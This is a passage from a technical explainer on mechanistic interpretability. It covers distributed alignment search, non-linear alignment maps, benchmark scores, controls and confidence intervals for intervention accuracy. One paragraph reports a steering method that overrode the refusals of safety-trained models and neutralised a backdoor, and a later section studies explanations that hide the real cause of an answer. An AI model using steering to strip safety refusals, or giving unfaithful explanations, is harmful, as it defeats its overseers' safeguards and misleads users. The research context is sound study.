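| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Last state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "sweet", the learned effect is no larger than the network's own effect. At "cherished", the network uses the site, but nearly all of the learned effect is in excess of the network's own. At the second "I", the learned effect is not evidence that the network uses the site.

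The check measures only the size of an effect, so a misleading direction can pass it. The misleading mix in the three-neuron network changed the output exactly as much as the whole state did, giving a ratio of 1. Whole-state patching is also a suitable target only when the desired answer is the source's own answer. In the carry example, swapping the carry from 30+47 into 17+25 should produce 32, but copying the whole state pushes the network towards 77. A learned subspace should do better here because it has to leave the other digits alone.

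### Concept DAS

Researchers have also changed the loss to make steering more reliable. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that maximising the probability of chosen outputs causes overfitting and sometimes unnatural text. Its method, Concept DAS, keeps the subspace swap but trains it to match the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The same subspace can steer towards a concept or away from it, and the data determine how strong the change should be.

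They tested Concept DAS on AxBench, a steering benchmark. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had found that prompting worked best on it, followed by fine-tuning. Concept DAS didn't always beat methods trained on preferences between outputs, but it may gain more from larger models. In two case studies, it overrode the refusals of safety-trained models and neutralised a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour) in a model's written reasoning. The models kept their general abilities in both studies.

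Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions with the Concept DAS loss. At the last state, the median effect of these directions was 0.91 to 1.06 T, depending on the model. This was much closer to T than with the usual loss, although individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 T. At sites inside the network, the loss still trains the direction to reproduce the output of the source run, even if the site contributes nothing to that output. Of the 4,630 sites where the whole state had no clear positive effect, directions trained with this loss had an effect at 3,720, and directions trained with the usual loss had one at 4,300. Matching probabilities therefore prevents most of the excess at the end of the network but doesn't reliably show which earlier sites the network uses.

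*Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao et al., 2026) explains that its method isn't suitable for finding intermediate variables. Suppose the base question has options A to D and the source question has E to H. After the answer's position is swapped, the model should choose one of the base's letters, such as B. But B isn't an option in the source, so the source run gives it almost no probability and the loss provides little guidance.

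Bao's tests on Gemma-2-2B fit this explanation. On school science questions, Concept DAS averaged 93% interchange intervention accuracy for the answer's letter, compared with 88% for ordinary DAS. For the answer's position, it reached 42%, compared with 76% for ordinary DAS and 43% for whole-state patching.

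## Must the subspace be linear?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) only rotates a network's activations, so it can find a variable only if the variable lies in a linear subspace. Replacing the rotation with a nonlinear map may reveal variables that DAS misses, but a flexible enough map can also make a network appear to contain variables that it doesn't have.

### The linear representation hypothesis

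According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode information in linear subspaces of their states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a narrower hypothesis, that individual neurons encode the information, and a broader one, that the encoding can take any form, linear or not. The strong version of the linear hypothesis covers all concepts and the weak version only some.

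Much of the evidence comes from interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of linear subspaces in arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and grammar, but note that this research assumes a linear form. Its successes support the weak version but give less support to the strong one, because a search limited to linear subspaces can't find a non-linear variable. A more general reason to expect linear encoding is that later layers can easily use information that a linear function can extract.

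As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Apparent exceptions can also turn out to have a linear representation. Researchers first found a non-linear representation of the board in a model trained on games of Othello, but others later found a linear one by describing each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

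Some features need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. If Monday is at the rightmost point of the circle, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, so swapping only that coordinate can't distinguish them. Swapping both coordinates in the plane can, so a circular feature needs two dimensions, but the subspace containing it can still be linear.

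### Onion representations in small recurrent networks

Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running state, provide a clearer exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens. Even the smallest, with 48 numbers in its state, repeated 95% of sequences perfectly.

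The team first used a version of DAS to look for a separate subspace for the token at each position, then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Both searches failed in the smallest networks. DAS succeeded in small control networks that don't receive their own previous output as input, so the small size of the state alone can't explain the failure.

The smallest networks distinguished positions by scale instead of direction. As an analogy, the digits 3, 7 and 2 can all fit into the single number 3.72. No direction holds only the middle digit, and copying the number from another sequence replaces all three digits. But someone who knows the scheme can change the 7 to a 4 by subtracting 0.3. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because each token occupies a layer of a different size. To replace one token with another, they added the difference between two learned vectors,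 multiplied by a factor that depended on the position.

| Intervention | 48 numbers | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The result refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, though only for small networks on an artificial task. It also suggests that networks use separate subspaces when they have enough room. The onion edit is fairly convincing evidence because it uses just one vector per token and a simple rule for the scale, so it has little capacity to compute the answers itself. But the edit also works in the largest networks, so its success doesn't rule out a linear description.

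### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

Csordás and colleagues had to guess the form of the representation. A more general approach is to replace the rotation with a learned invertible function φ. The swap then works as in DAS, and the inverse φ⁻¹ turns the result back into an ordinary state.

Sutter and colleagues proved that this test becomes trivial if φ can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, some φ makes the network match any algorithm that solves the same task, on every swap:

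1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs give different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that makes the network prefer it to all the others.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a coordinate to spare in every layer.
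5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, leaving aside rounding errors. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same state in a small trained network. The third assumption can fail in theory, because the final layer may be unable to rank some word first, but earlier work suggests this is rare in practice.

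The proof constructs φ as follows. A network reaches only countably many states on actual inputs, while the space around them contains uncountably many points. φ can therefore send each of these states to a point where every coordinate on its own identifies the input, so any one coordinate determines the value of every variable in the algorithm.

A swap between two different inputs produces a point with one input's serial number in one coordinate and the other's in the rest. No real input produces this combination, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused state. The two serial numbers together determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap. By the third assumption, some network state leads to that answer, and so do all states close enough to it. Some of these states are always unused, so φ⁻¹ can send each combination to a different one. When the algorithm's variables are in several layers,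 the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

### A network with no carry

A toy network for adding two-digit numbers shows how the map can compute the carry itself, even when the network's last step doesn't use it. The network's state consists of a label, formed by joining the two numbers being added, and the answer. The state is (1725, 42) for 17+25 and (3047, 77) for 30+47. The last step outputs the answer already in the state, so it doesn't need the carry.

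Suppose φ maps the states for 17+25 and 30+47 to (1725, 1725) and (3047, 3047). Copying the first entry from 30+47 into 17+25 gives (3047, 1725). The school algorithm predicts 32 when the carry in 17+25 is replaced with the carry from 30+47, so let φ⁻¹ map (3047, 1725) to (30471725, 32), a state that no sum produces. The network then outputs 32, matching the prediction. If φ followed a similar rule for every other pair, the network would pass every swap test for the carry.

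The network only output the second number. The designer of φ had to work out that 17+25 without its carry gives 32. A different φ could return 37, which is the prediction for a subspace that holds the full sum of the ones digits. The same network could therefore pass the tests for both hypotheses.

A rotation can't do this. Swapping along one direction changes the answer by a fixed multiple of the difference in labels plus a fixed multiple of the difference in answers, and no choice of multiples reproduces the carry for every pair of sums.

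### Aligning networks that can't do the task

The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can, using a reversible network for φ. Each layer adds a learned function of one part of the state to the rest, and subtracting the same function undoes the step. More or wider layers make φ more powerful.

They began with a small network trained to compare two pairs of shapes. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS study. With a ten-layer reversible map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so they could no longer use it to tell where the network makes its comparisons. On a version of the network with random weights, the most powerful map still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% by chance.

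The one exception was the algorithm that stores the first shape itself, for which no map scored much above 50%. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on only 1,000 pairs, it scored over 99% on those pairs, but with 1.28 million pairs it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. They concluded that the map was probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof, although it could memorise a small set of pairs.

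They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the apple task. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second name in the opening clause. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the reversible map aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes. With random weights, IIA was 100% at every size. After training, it was lower in the two smallest models, perhaps because their states had become too similar for the map to separate easily.

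These results don't conflict with the fifth assumption, that the network solves the task, because that assumption matters only when there is no swap. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its own answer. IIA here counted only runs with a swap, in which the map can supply answers that the network couldn't have computed.

### The case for keeping the map linear

The proof doesn't apply if φ is limited to rotations, and there is some evidence that rotations identify the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one of two equivalent algorithms, "(A and B) or (B and C)" or "B and (A or C)", where each letter stands for a pair of matching shapes. In the layer where they had built in the variables, rotations scored almost perfectly for the algorithm the network was trained to use and about 65% to 75% for the other, while reversible maps scored almost perfectly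 for both.

However, this comparison favours rotations, because the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons. It doesn't show how these would perform on a network with an onion representation, where Csordás and colleagues found that rotations scored close to zero.

Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear maps also learned part of the task in some of the Pythia experiments, because the maps' IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy. A swap that merely transferred the model's own variable shouldn't normally make the model better at the task.

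*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes one way this can happen. Suppose a model's state has one number for the subject's gender (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and another for the verb (−1 for "is", 1 for "are"). No later layer uses the gender. The state is (−1, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (1, −1) for "The woman next to the counter", and both should continue with "is".

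The linear map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) turns these states into (−1, 0) and (1, −2). Replacing the first state's first entry with the second state's gives (1, 0), and undoing the map gives (1, 1). The model now continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The swap connects a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output, as if gender determined the verb's number. Rotations can do this too if gender varies enough. The model normally uses the verb direction, unlike the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described.

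Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the map to be linear therefore makes a spurious alignment harder to find, but an alignment with a high IIA can still be spurious.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

Researchers could instead report how complex a map has to be to reach a given accuracy. The largest Pythia model began to learn the apple task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training progressed. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

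The complexity needed therefore does seem to depend on what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to interpret this as support for the linear hypothesis, but admit they can't formally justify the intuition. There is no agreed standard for how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. The same problem arose with probes, where a complex classifier can memorise the property it is supposed to detect. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise complexity, but never settled on one.

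The limit can be on something other than the number of layers. Sun and Toneva, for example, define a network's representations using linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, so a map can't amplify a faint trace in the state into a strong signal.

### Testing the map on new inputs

A map that has memorised its training pairs should fail on new ones, but the test result depends on what is new about them. In the main apple-task experiment, the test sentences were new but the names were not, and the random networks still scored 100%. When Sutter and colleagues tested with new names, they could no longer align the random-weight 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, the reversible map remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

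This is the most useful check because it distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't, even with a powerful map. It isn't sufficient, though. The shapes task tested maps on newly generated shapes, and powerful maps still reached over 80% in a random network. They also fitted both algorithms in the networks built to use only one. A researcher therefore has to decide which changes, such as new names, a real variable should survive, and test those.

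### Restricting which interventions count

Another option is to restrict the operations on the network instead of the form of the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that perhaps only meaningful operations on suitable parts of the system should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. This would exclude the addition example, where the "swap" replaces the state with one chosen for its answer. They don't give a general rule for which operations are meaningful, and think the choice should depend on what we want from an explanation.

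Requiring realistic states wouldn't be enough. The network's state for 10+22 is (1022, 32), and φ⁻¹ could send the swapped point to (1022.001, 32), which is almost the same. A similar choice of φ usually works in the proof, because states close to a real state that gives the right answer also give that answer.

It may also help to require that each variable correspond to a specific part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents a variable, so a researcher has to specify that correspondence separately. But in the proof each variable has its own coordinate after φ is applied, so this requirement helps only if φ is also restricted.

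### Non-linear entries to the shared task

The 2025 competition described by Arad and colleagues also had a track for finding causal variables. A team led by Lea Hirlimann entered two non-linear extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small MLP during training. The other uses only a tanh function, which squeezes each feature to between −1 and 1. The table shows their IIA in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers and types of input pair.

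| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75% | 84% | 83% |
| Country of a city | 58% | 70% | 70% |
| Language of a city | 63% | 72% | 72% |
| Position of the answer, multiple choice | 77% | not entered | 81% |
| Letter of the answer, multiple choice | 94% | not entered | 95% |
| Carry in addition | 54% | 53% | not entered |

The gains on cities are large, but they don't show that the model represents countries or languages non-linearly. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps can find features that aren't in the model, and call for further checks. That concern seems weaker for the MLP version. The team used the MLP only in training, so it can't have computed the answers during the final tests, and it may just have helped gradient descent find a better subspace. The tanh version did equally well on cities without an MLP, so most of the gain there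 doesn't depend on the more powerful map. Neither version gives evidence that the model represents the carry non-linearly, since the only one entered for the carry did no better than DAS.

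## Which methods score best, and how far can the scores be trusted?

The competition scores for the tanh and MLP versions of distributed alignment search (DAS) come from the causal-variable track of MIB, the benchmark that also ranks circuit methods. This track compares methods for finding a named variable inside a language model, and tests them all on the same models, input pairs and high-level algorithms.

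### How the track tests a claimed variable

For each variable, a competitor submits a function that turns the state at a site into a list of features, along with the function's inverse. The competitor also submits the positions in the list that they claim hold the variable. For DAS, the function is a rotation. The site can change with the input, for example to follow the letter of the correct option in a question. The organisers swap the chosen features between the inputs in hidden test pairs and measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They leave out pairs where the model gets either input wrong, so the scores cover only how the model reaches correct answers.

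Mueller and colleagues ran five methods as baselines. DAS learns its own directions from the algorithm's answers. Three methods start from existing features (single neurons, principal components or the features of a published sparse autoencoder) and train a mask that picks which to swap. The fifth swaps the whole state. On most tasks, the researchers tried every layer and a few token positions. The table gives the IIA at the best layer for ARC (Easy), a set of four-option school science questions, and for two-digit addition.

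| Method | Answer's position, Gemma-2 | Answer's position, Llama-3.1 | Answer's letter, Gemma-2 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88% | 84% | 94% | 35% | 65% |
| Masked neurons | 80% | 82% | 99% | 43% | 58% |
| Masked principal components | 81% | 83% | 98% | 44% | 56% |
| Masked SAE features | 70% | 67% | 89% | 44% | 55% |
| Whole state | 74% | 72% | 100% | 35% | 45% |

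Each position score is an average over three kinds of source, which change the answer's position, the letters, or both. A subspace with no effect would pass only on sources that change just the letters, so it would score about 33%. All five methods score much higher.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS is the best method overall and that SAE features are no better than single neurons. In Gemma, masked SAE features did slightly worse on the answer's position than swapping the whole state. This may be because an SAE rebuilds a state imperfectly and the team left this error at its base value, so even selecting every feature would not have replaced the whole state. The comparison also covers only variables that researchers named in advance, while many people use SAEs to look for concepts they haven't thought of.

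DAS leads less consistently than the overall ranking suggests. On the answer's position in Llama, it beat masked principal components by one point at the best layer and by two points on average over layers (74% against 72%). Layer averages are also hard to interpret, because a variable may exist in only some layers, in which case a good method should fail in the others.

The scores for the answer's letter are weak evidence of how well the methods work, because swapping the whole state at the last token of the last layer always transfers the source's answer. The benchmark also doesn't penalise large subspaces. Mueller and colleagues gave DAS 16 dimensions for the position and the carry, but half of the residual stream's dimensions for the letter.

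For the apple task, they replaced IIA with the squared error in predicting the logit difference. Their high-level model for GPT-2 small is

logit difference = 0.048 + 2.005 × position signal + 0.768 × name signal

where each signal is 1 normally and −1 after a swap that reverses it. DAS had the lowest average squared error, 2.20 for the position of the repeated name and 2.08 for the name itself. Taking the square root of 2.08 gives a typical error of 1.4, while reversing the name signal should change the logit difference by only 1.5. Some of that error may just be variation between sentences that the formula ignores, but the evidence for a separate name variable is weaker than a ranking of methods would suggest.

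The 2025 competition added no new linear method, so the linear results that Arad and colleagues report come from these same baselines. Competitors submitted nothing for ARC or the apple task.

### Does a low score count against the method or the hypothesis?

The low scores for the carry could mean that the models have no carry variable, or that the methods failed to find one. Mueller and colleagues regard the Gemma results as no better than chance. Llama's score of 65% looks more promising, but a different variable could explain most of it.

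In half of the test pairs, such as 17+75 with 11+71, the answer's tens digit changes whenever the carry does, here from 9 to 8. A subspace that held the answer's tens digit would therefore pass all of these but fail nearly all the random pairs in the other half. With 17+25 as the base and 30+47 as the source, for example, it would give 72 instead of 32. Its overall score would be a little over 50%, even if the model had no carry variable. When Mueller and colleagues looked at the two kinds of pair separately in Llama, the swaps seemed to work on the first kind and failed completely on the random pairs. They think the subspace probably represents the tens digit.

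This is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than against the method, because the same methods found the answer's position in both models, and Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find a subspace for the sum in the same Llama model. But a linear search could still miss a carry that the model represents non-linearly, and Mueller and colleagues didn't tune the settings exhaustively.

In Gemma, masked neurons and masked principal components scored 8 to 9 points higher than DAS on the carry. Both methods also select linear subspaces, so DAS missed better ones, either because they need more than 16 dimensions or because gradient descent failed to find them. A poor score from one method at one rank is therefore weak evidence that a variable is absent. The evidence is stronger when several methods fail on that variable but succeed on others in the same model.

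### What an average hides

An IIA of 50% could mean that every swap has an even chance of working. It could also mean that the inputs form two equal groups, and swaps always work within a group but never between groups. In the second case, the explanation is right within each group, and the researcher needs to find out what distinguishes the groups.

Li and colleagues designed a method for finding such groups, which they call buckets. They link two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the answer the algorithm predicts. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and put the remaining inputs in another bucket. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to. This step matters because a search through many inputs can find a group that agrees by luck.

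They tried this on a task where Gemma-2-2B-Instruct reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model tracks the relevant statement's position and uses it to look up the name. When they patched the whole state at layer 15, only 24% of pairs were linked. Most questions in the main bucket were about the first three statements or the last one, and most in the other bucket were about the six in between. Other researchers had already noticed this pattern by plotting the results for each position, but here the swaps alone revealed it.

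A rule based only on the statement's position picked out new inputs on which IIA was 90%, and a classifier using SAE features picked out inputs on which it was 98%. If the four positions in the main bucket are equally common, three quarters of its pairs involve two different positions, and in those pairs the swap should change the answer. The high score is therefore good evidence for the hypothesis on these inputs.

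High accuracy within a bucket is sometimes less informative. Li and colleagues also tested a subspace for the language spoken in a city, using Llama-3.1-8B. Its IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping the language between two cities that share it should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would also score highly. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general.

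Buckets can also show which variable is missing from an algorithm. In the logic task, "(A and B) or C", the first split led Li and colleagues to add "A and B" as a variable. They then tested that variable at an earlier site. It fitted imperfectly there, and the new split followed the value of A. This suggests that the network computes "A and B" first, although "(A or C) and (B or C)" would give the same answers.

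### What the method finds when there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and that researchers should run their whole analysis on systems they know lack the mechanism they are looking for.

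For a learned subspace, four controls are especially useful.

| Control | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | The search has memorised its training pairs |
| Random subspaces of the same rank | Swapping any part of the state of that size has much the same effect |
| Shuffled labels | The search can fit answers that have nothing to do with the inputs |
| Untrained networks | The inputs, the architecture or the search can produce the result without any learned mechanism |

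Random subspaces are the easiest control to beat because they aren't trained. A trained subspace should score higher even if it only fits chance patterns in the data. With shuffled labels or an untrained network, the researcher repeats the training, so the control can fit chance patterns too. If the method scores high on the training pairs with shuffled labels, it can memorise them. Its score on fresh pairs then shows how often it is right by luck, for instance because some answers are common.

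The comparison with untrained networks can be turned into a p-value. If a researcher analyses B of them and c score at least as high as the trained network, then

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

Suppose DAS scores 88% in the trained network and at most 70% in each of 20 untrained copies, with a new search run for each copy. Then p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy had also reached 88%, p would be 2/21, or 0.095. The reversible maps that Sutter and colleagues tested on the apple task would fail this test badly, because they scored 100% even in networks with random weights.

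*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 randomly initialised copies at any layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers passed.

A third experiment tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the states of Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. The trained layers raised this share slightly, while random layers reduced it to about 38% by the end of the network. Comparing the trained network with guessing would have made its layers seem to add information that was mostly in the word vectors already.

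These controls don't replace the comparison with whole-state patching, since a learned subspace can pass them and still have a larger effect than the whole state. Two incompatible explanations can also score equally well. In the same paper's example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so a circuit with only the first unit scores as well as a circuit with only the second. Setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out both circuits because each omits one of the units. It is usually less obvious which interventions to add in a large network than in this small one.

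### A confidence interval for swap accuracy

Researchers usually report IIA as a single number, although they measure it on a limited sample of pairs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes how to attach an interval to it. If n random pairs give an observed accuracy, the true accuracy lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of it, except with probability at most δ. Suppose the network and the algorithm agree on 880 of 1,000 pairs, and δ is 0.05. Then ln(40) is 3.69, dividing by 2,000 gives 0.00184, and the square root is 0.043. The interval runs from 83.7% to 92.3%.

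This holds only if the researcher fixed the subspace and the number of pairs in advance. If 88% was the best score among 26 layers (the number in Gemma-2-2B), a simple correction is to divide δ by 26, which widens the interval to 82.1–93.9%.

Many differences between methods can't be interpreted because the test sets are too small. The benchmark's simple multiple-choice task has 50 questions in its hidden test set, which gives a margin of error of 19 points. On that task, the MLP version of DAS scored 94% for the answer's position at Llama's best layer, and ordinary DAS scored 91%. The benchmark pairs each question with several sources, but the results aren't independent because they share the same 50 questions. Exact intervals for yes/no outcomes are narrower than this margin implies, but still much wider than the three-point gap between the two methods.

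### Stopping early and searching for failures

In practice, researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good. Repeated checks give luck more chances to produce a high score, so the ordinary interval no longer applies. Asiaee deals with this by giving the check after n pairs its own share of the permitted error,

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, however long the experiment runs. After 1,000 pairs the share is about 0.00000003, which widens the margin from 4.3 to 9.5 points. An observed 88% now gives an interval from 78.5% to 97.5%, but the researcher can stop at any time.

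A second method gives much narrower intervals when the results vary little. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true accuracy is higher than some value m. After n swaps the gambler has

(1 + λ_1(Y_1 − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Y_n − m))

where Y_t is 1 if swap t gives the predicted answer and 0 otherwise, and λ_t is the size of the bet, which the gambler chooses before seeing the result. If the accuracy really is m, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A researcher can therefore reject any m against which the gambler reaches 20.

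For example, if every swap succeeds and each bet is 0.5, the money staked against m = 0.9 grows by 5% per swap and passes 20 after 62 swaps. In Asiaee's experiment with a perfect match, the betting method needed 64 swaps to show that accuracy was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 889. On the apple task, the betting method needed 357 runs to show that a circuit of 13 heads in GPT-2 small restores at least 95% of the normal behaviour on average. The simpler method hadn't shown this after 2,000 runs.

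Even a narrow interval applies only to the kind of swap in the sample. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units from one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then compared the smaller network with the original. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Researchers who report IIA therefore need to state how they chose the swaps.

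A researcher may also want to test more of the swaps that seem likely to fail. Suppose hard swaps make up 10% of the intended sample and fail half the time, while the rest fail 5% of the time. The true accuracy is then 90.5%. If the researcher draws 30% of the sample only from hard swaps and the other 70% as intended, hard swaps make up 37% of the total, and the plain average falls to 78%.

To correct this, Asiaee weights each result by its intended frequency divided by its actual frequency. Hard swaps get a weight of 0.10/0.37, or 0.27, and the others get 0.90/0.63, or 1.43, which brings the average back to 90.5%. Keeping part of the sample random prevents any weight from becoming very large.

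The correction works even if the researcher changes the sampling plan after every result. However, concentrating on likely failures didn't save much effort in Asiaee's tests. To show that a poor match was below 70% accurate, a sampler that learned from past failures needed a median of 118 swaps over five runs, compared with 88 for random sampling. To show that a good match was at least 90% accurate, it needed 3,800 swaps, compared with 1,217 for random sampling.

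## Does the name given to a subspace predict what it does?

A researcher can be confident that swapping a subspace gives the predicted answer 90% of the time and still have given the subspace the wrong name. If a label such as "country of the city" is right, the subspace should affect every question that depends on the country, including questions outside the test pairs, but not questions about, say, the city's population.

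A subspace can pass on the test pairs even when its label is wrong. The entailment subspace in BERT passed, although it probably encoded the identities of two words, and Qwen's late logic subspace kept the logic task working by carrying the digits 1 and 2.

### A "truth" subspace that held the model's own answer

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 study, tested three instruction-tuned language models on verifying arithmetic and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a subspace that encoded whether the arithmetic was correct. It found one that could steer the models' wrong answers towards right ones, as the label "arithmetic truth" would predict.

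They then trained one probe to predict the model's own answer and another to predict the correct answer. On new samples, the first was right every time, but the second did no better than guessing. They concluded that the subspace represents which answer the model leans towards, rather than which answer is correct.

These two results are consistent only if the models were right about half the time on those samples. If a model were right 90% of the time, a probe could predict the truth with 90% accuracy by reading the model's answer. On most ordinary test sets, a subspace that represents the model's answer would therefore look like a good representation of the truth.

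A subspace with no information about the truth can still correct mistakes. If a model wrongly calls a sum false, moving the subspace to its value for "true" changes the answer to "true", which happens to be right. Moving it could just as easily turn right answers into wrong ones. The models also did better when they reasoned step by step, and the researchers found that this worked by bypassing the subspace. That is further evidence against the label, because we would expect a model to rely on a truth variable when it gets the arithmetic right.

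A label can also fail in the opposite way, when a variable is easy to decode but has little effect. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle that involves searching and backtracking. They found directions that indicated whether the model's reasoning was on the right track, but no direction where intervening consistently improved the reasoning. If a direction that indicates correct reasoning only records progress, changing it wouldn't repair the reasoning, so "the reasoning is on track" could be an accurate name for it but "what keeps the reasoning on track" would be wrong.

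### Finding cases where the labels disagree

A label test has four steps:

1. Write down what each candidate label implies before looking at any results.
2. Find inputs for which the labels imply different outcomes.
3. Swap the subspace on inputs that played no part in finding it.
4. Score the changes that each label predicts and, separately, the changes that it rules out.

Suppose a model judges whether sums are true or false, and the candidate labels for a subspace are "truth" and "the model's own answer". The base input is "17 + 25 = 43", which the model correctly calls false. The table shows what should happen after a swap from each of four sources.

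| Source | Correct? | Model's answer to the source | If the subspace holds the truth | If it holds the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 47 = 77 | Yes | "True" | Moves towards "true" | Moves towards "true" |
| 38 + 46 = 84 | Yes | "False" | Moves towards "true" | No change |
| 26 + 19 = 35 | No | "True" | No change | Moves towards "true" |
| 11 + 71 = 92 | No | "False" | No change | No change |

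The predictions from the labels "truth" and "the model's own answer" differ only for sources that the model gets wrong. Suppose that the subspace holds the model's answer and that the researcher uses equal numbers of each kind of source. The label "truth" predicts a change for both kinds of correct sum, but only one kind produces it, so the label scores 50% on predicted changes. It predicts no change for either kind of incorrect sum, but one kind does produce a change, so it also scores 50% on those predictions. "The model's own answer" scores 100% on both.

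If the researcher had used only sums that the model gets right, both labels would have scored 100%. Benchmarks such as MIB, which leave out the model's mistakes, therefore can't distinguish the correct answer from the model's answer.

The table gives directions of change because swapping a perfect truth variable might shift the logits without changing the answer. A model that makes mistakes can't be following that variable alone, so something else must sometimes outweigh it.

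The subspace could also hold the word "yes" instead of a verdict on the sum. To test this, the researcher can take "Is 30 + 47 = 77 right?" as the source and "Is 17 + 25 = 43 wrong?" as the base. The correct answer to both is "yes". If the subspace holds the verdict that the sum is right, the swap should change the base's answer to "no". If it holds the word "yes", the answer should stay "yes".

Both scores are necessary because swapping the whole state would produce most of the predicted changes but also many that are inconsistent with the label, while swapping a subspace the model doesn't use would produce neither kind of change.

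Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, followed similar rules in a study of whether models use the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, the explanations gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases.

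Eftekharizadeh fixed the analysis and its controls in advance, chose the sites without looking at intervention effects, and analysed the final test questions only once. In one model, a direction that predicted which option the expert had named also clearly affected the explanation. Its effect was larger than that of random directions with matching geometry, with three random seeds. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so at most 39% could depend on which option the expert had named. A comparison with random directions alone would not have shown this.

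Eftekharizadeh interprets such a failure as "not established", since the model might use the expert's opinion through some other subspace. In a fourth model, one test passed, but the intervention and its control had changed the state by different amounts. The swap had also changed both which option the expert named and whether that option matched the model's answer, so the test couldn't show which of the two the subspace should be named after.

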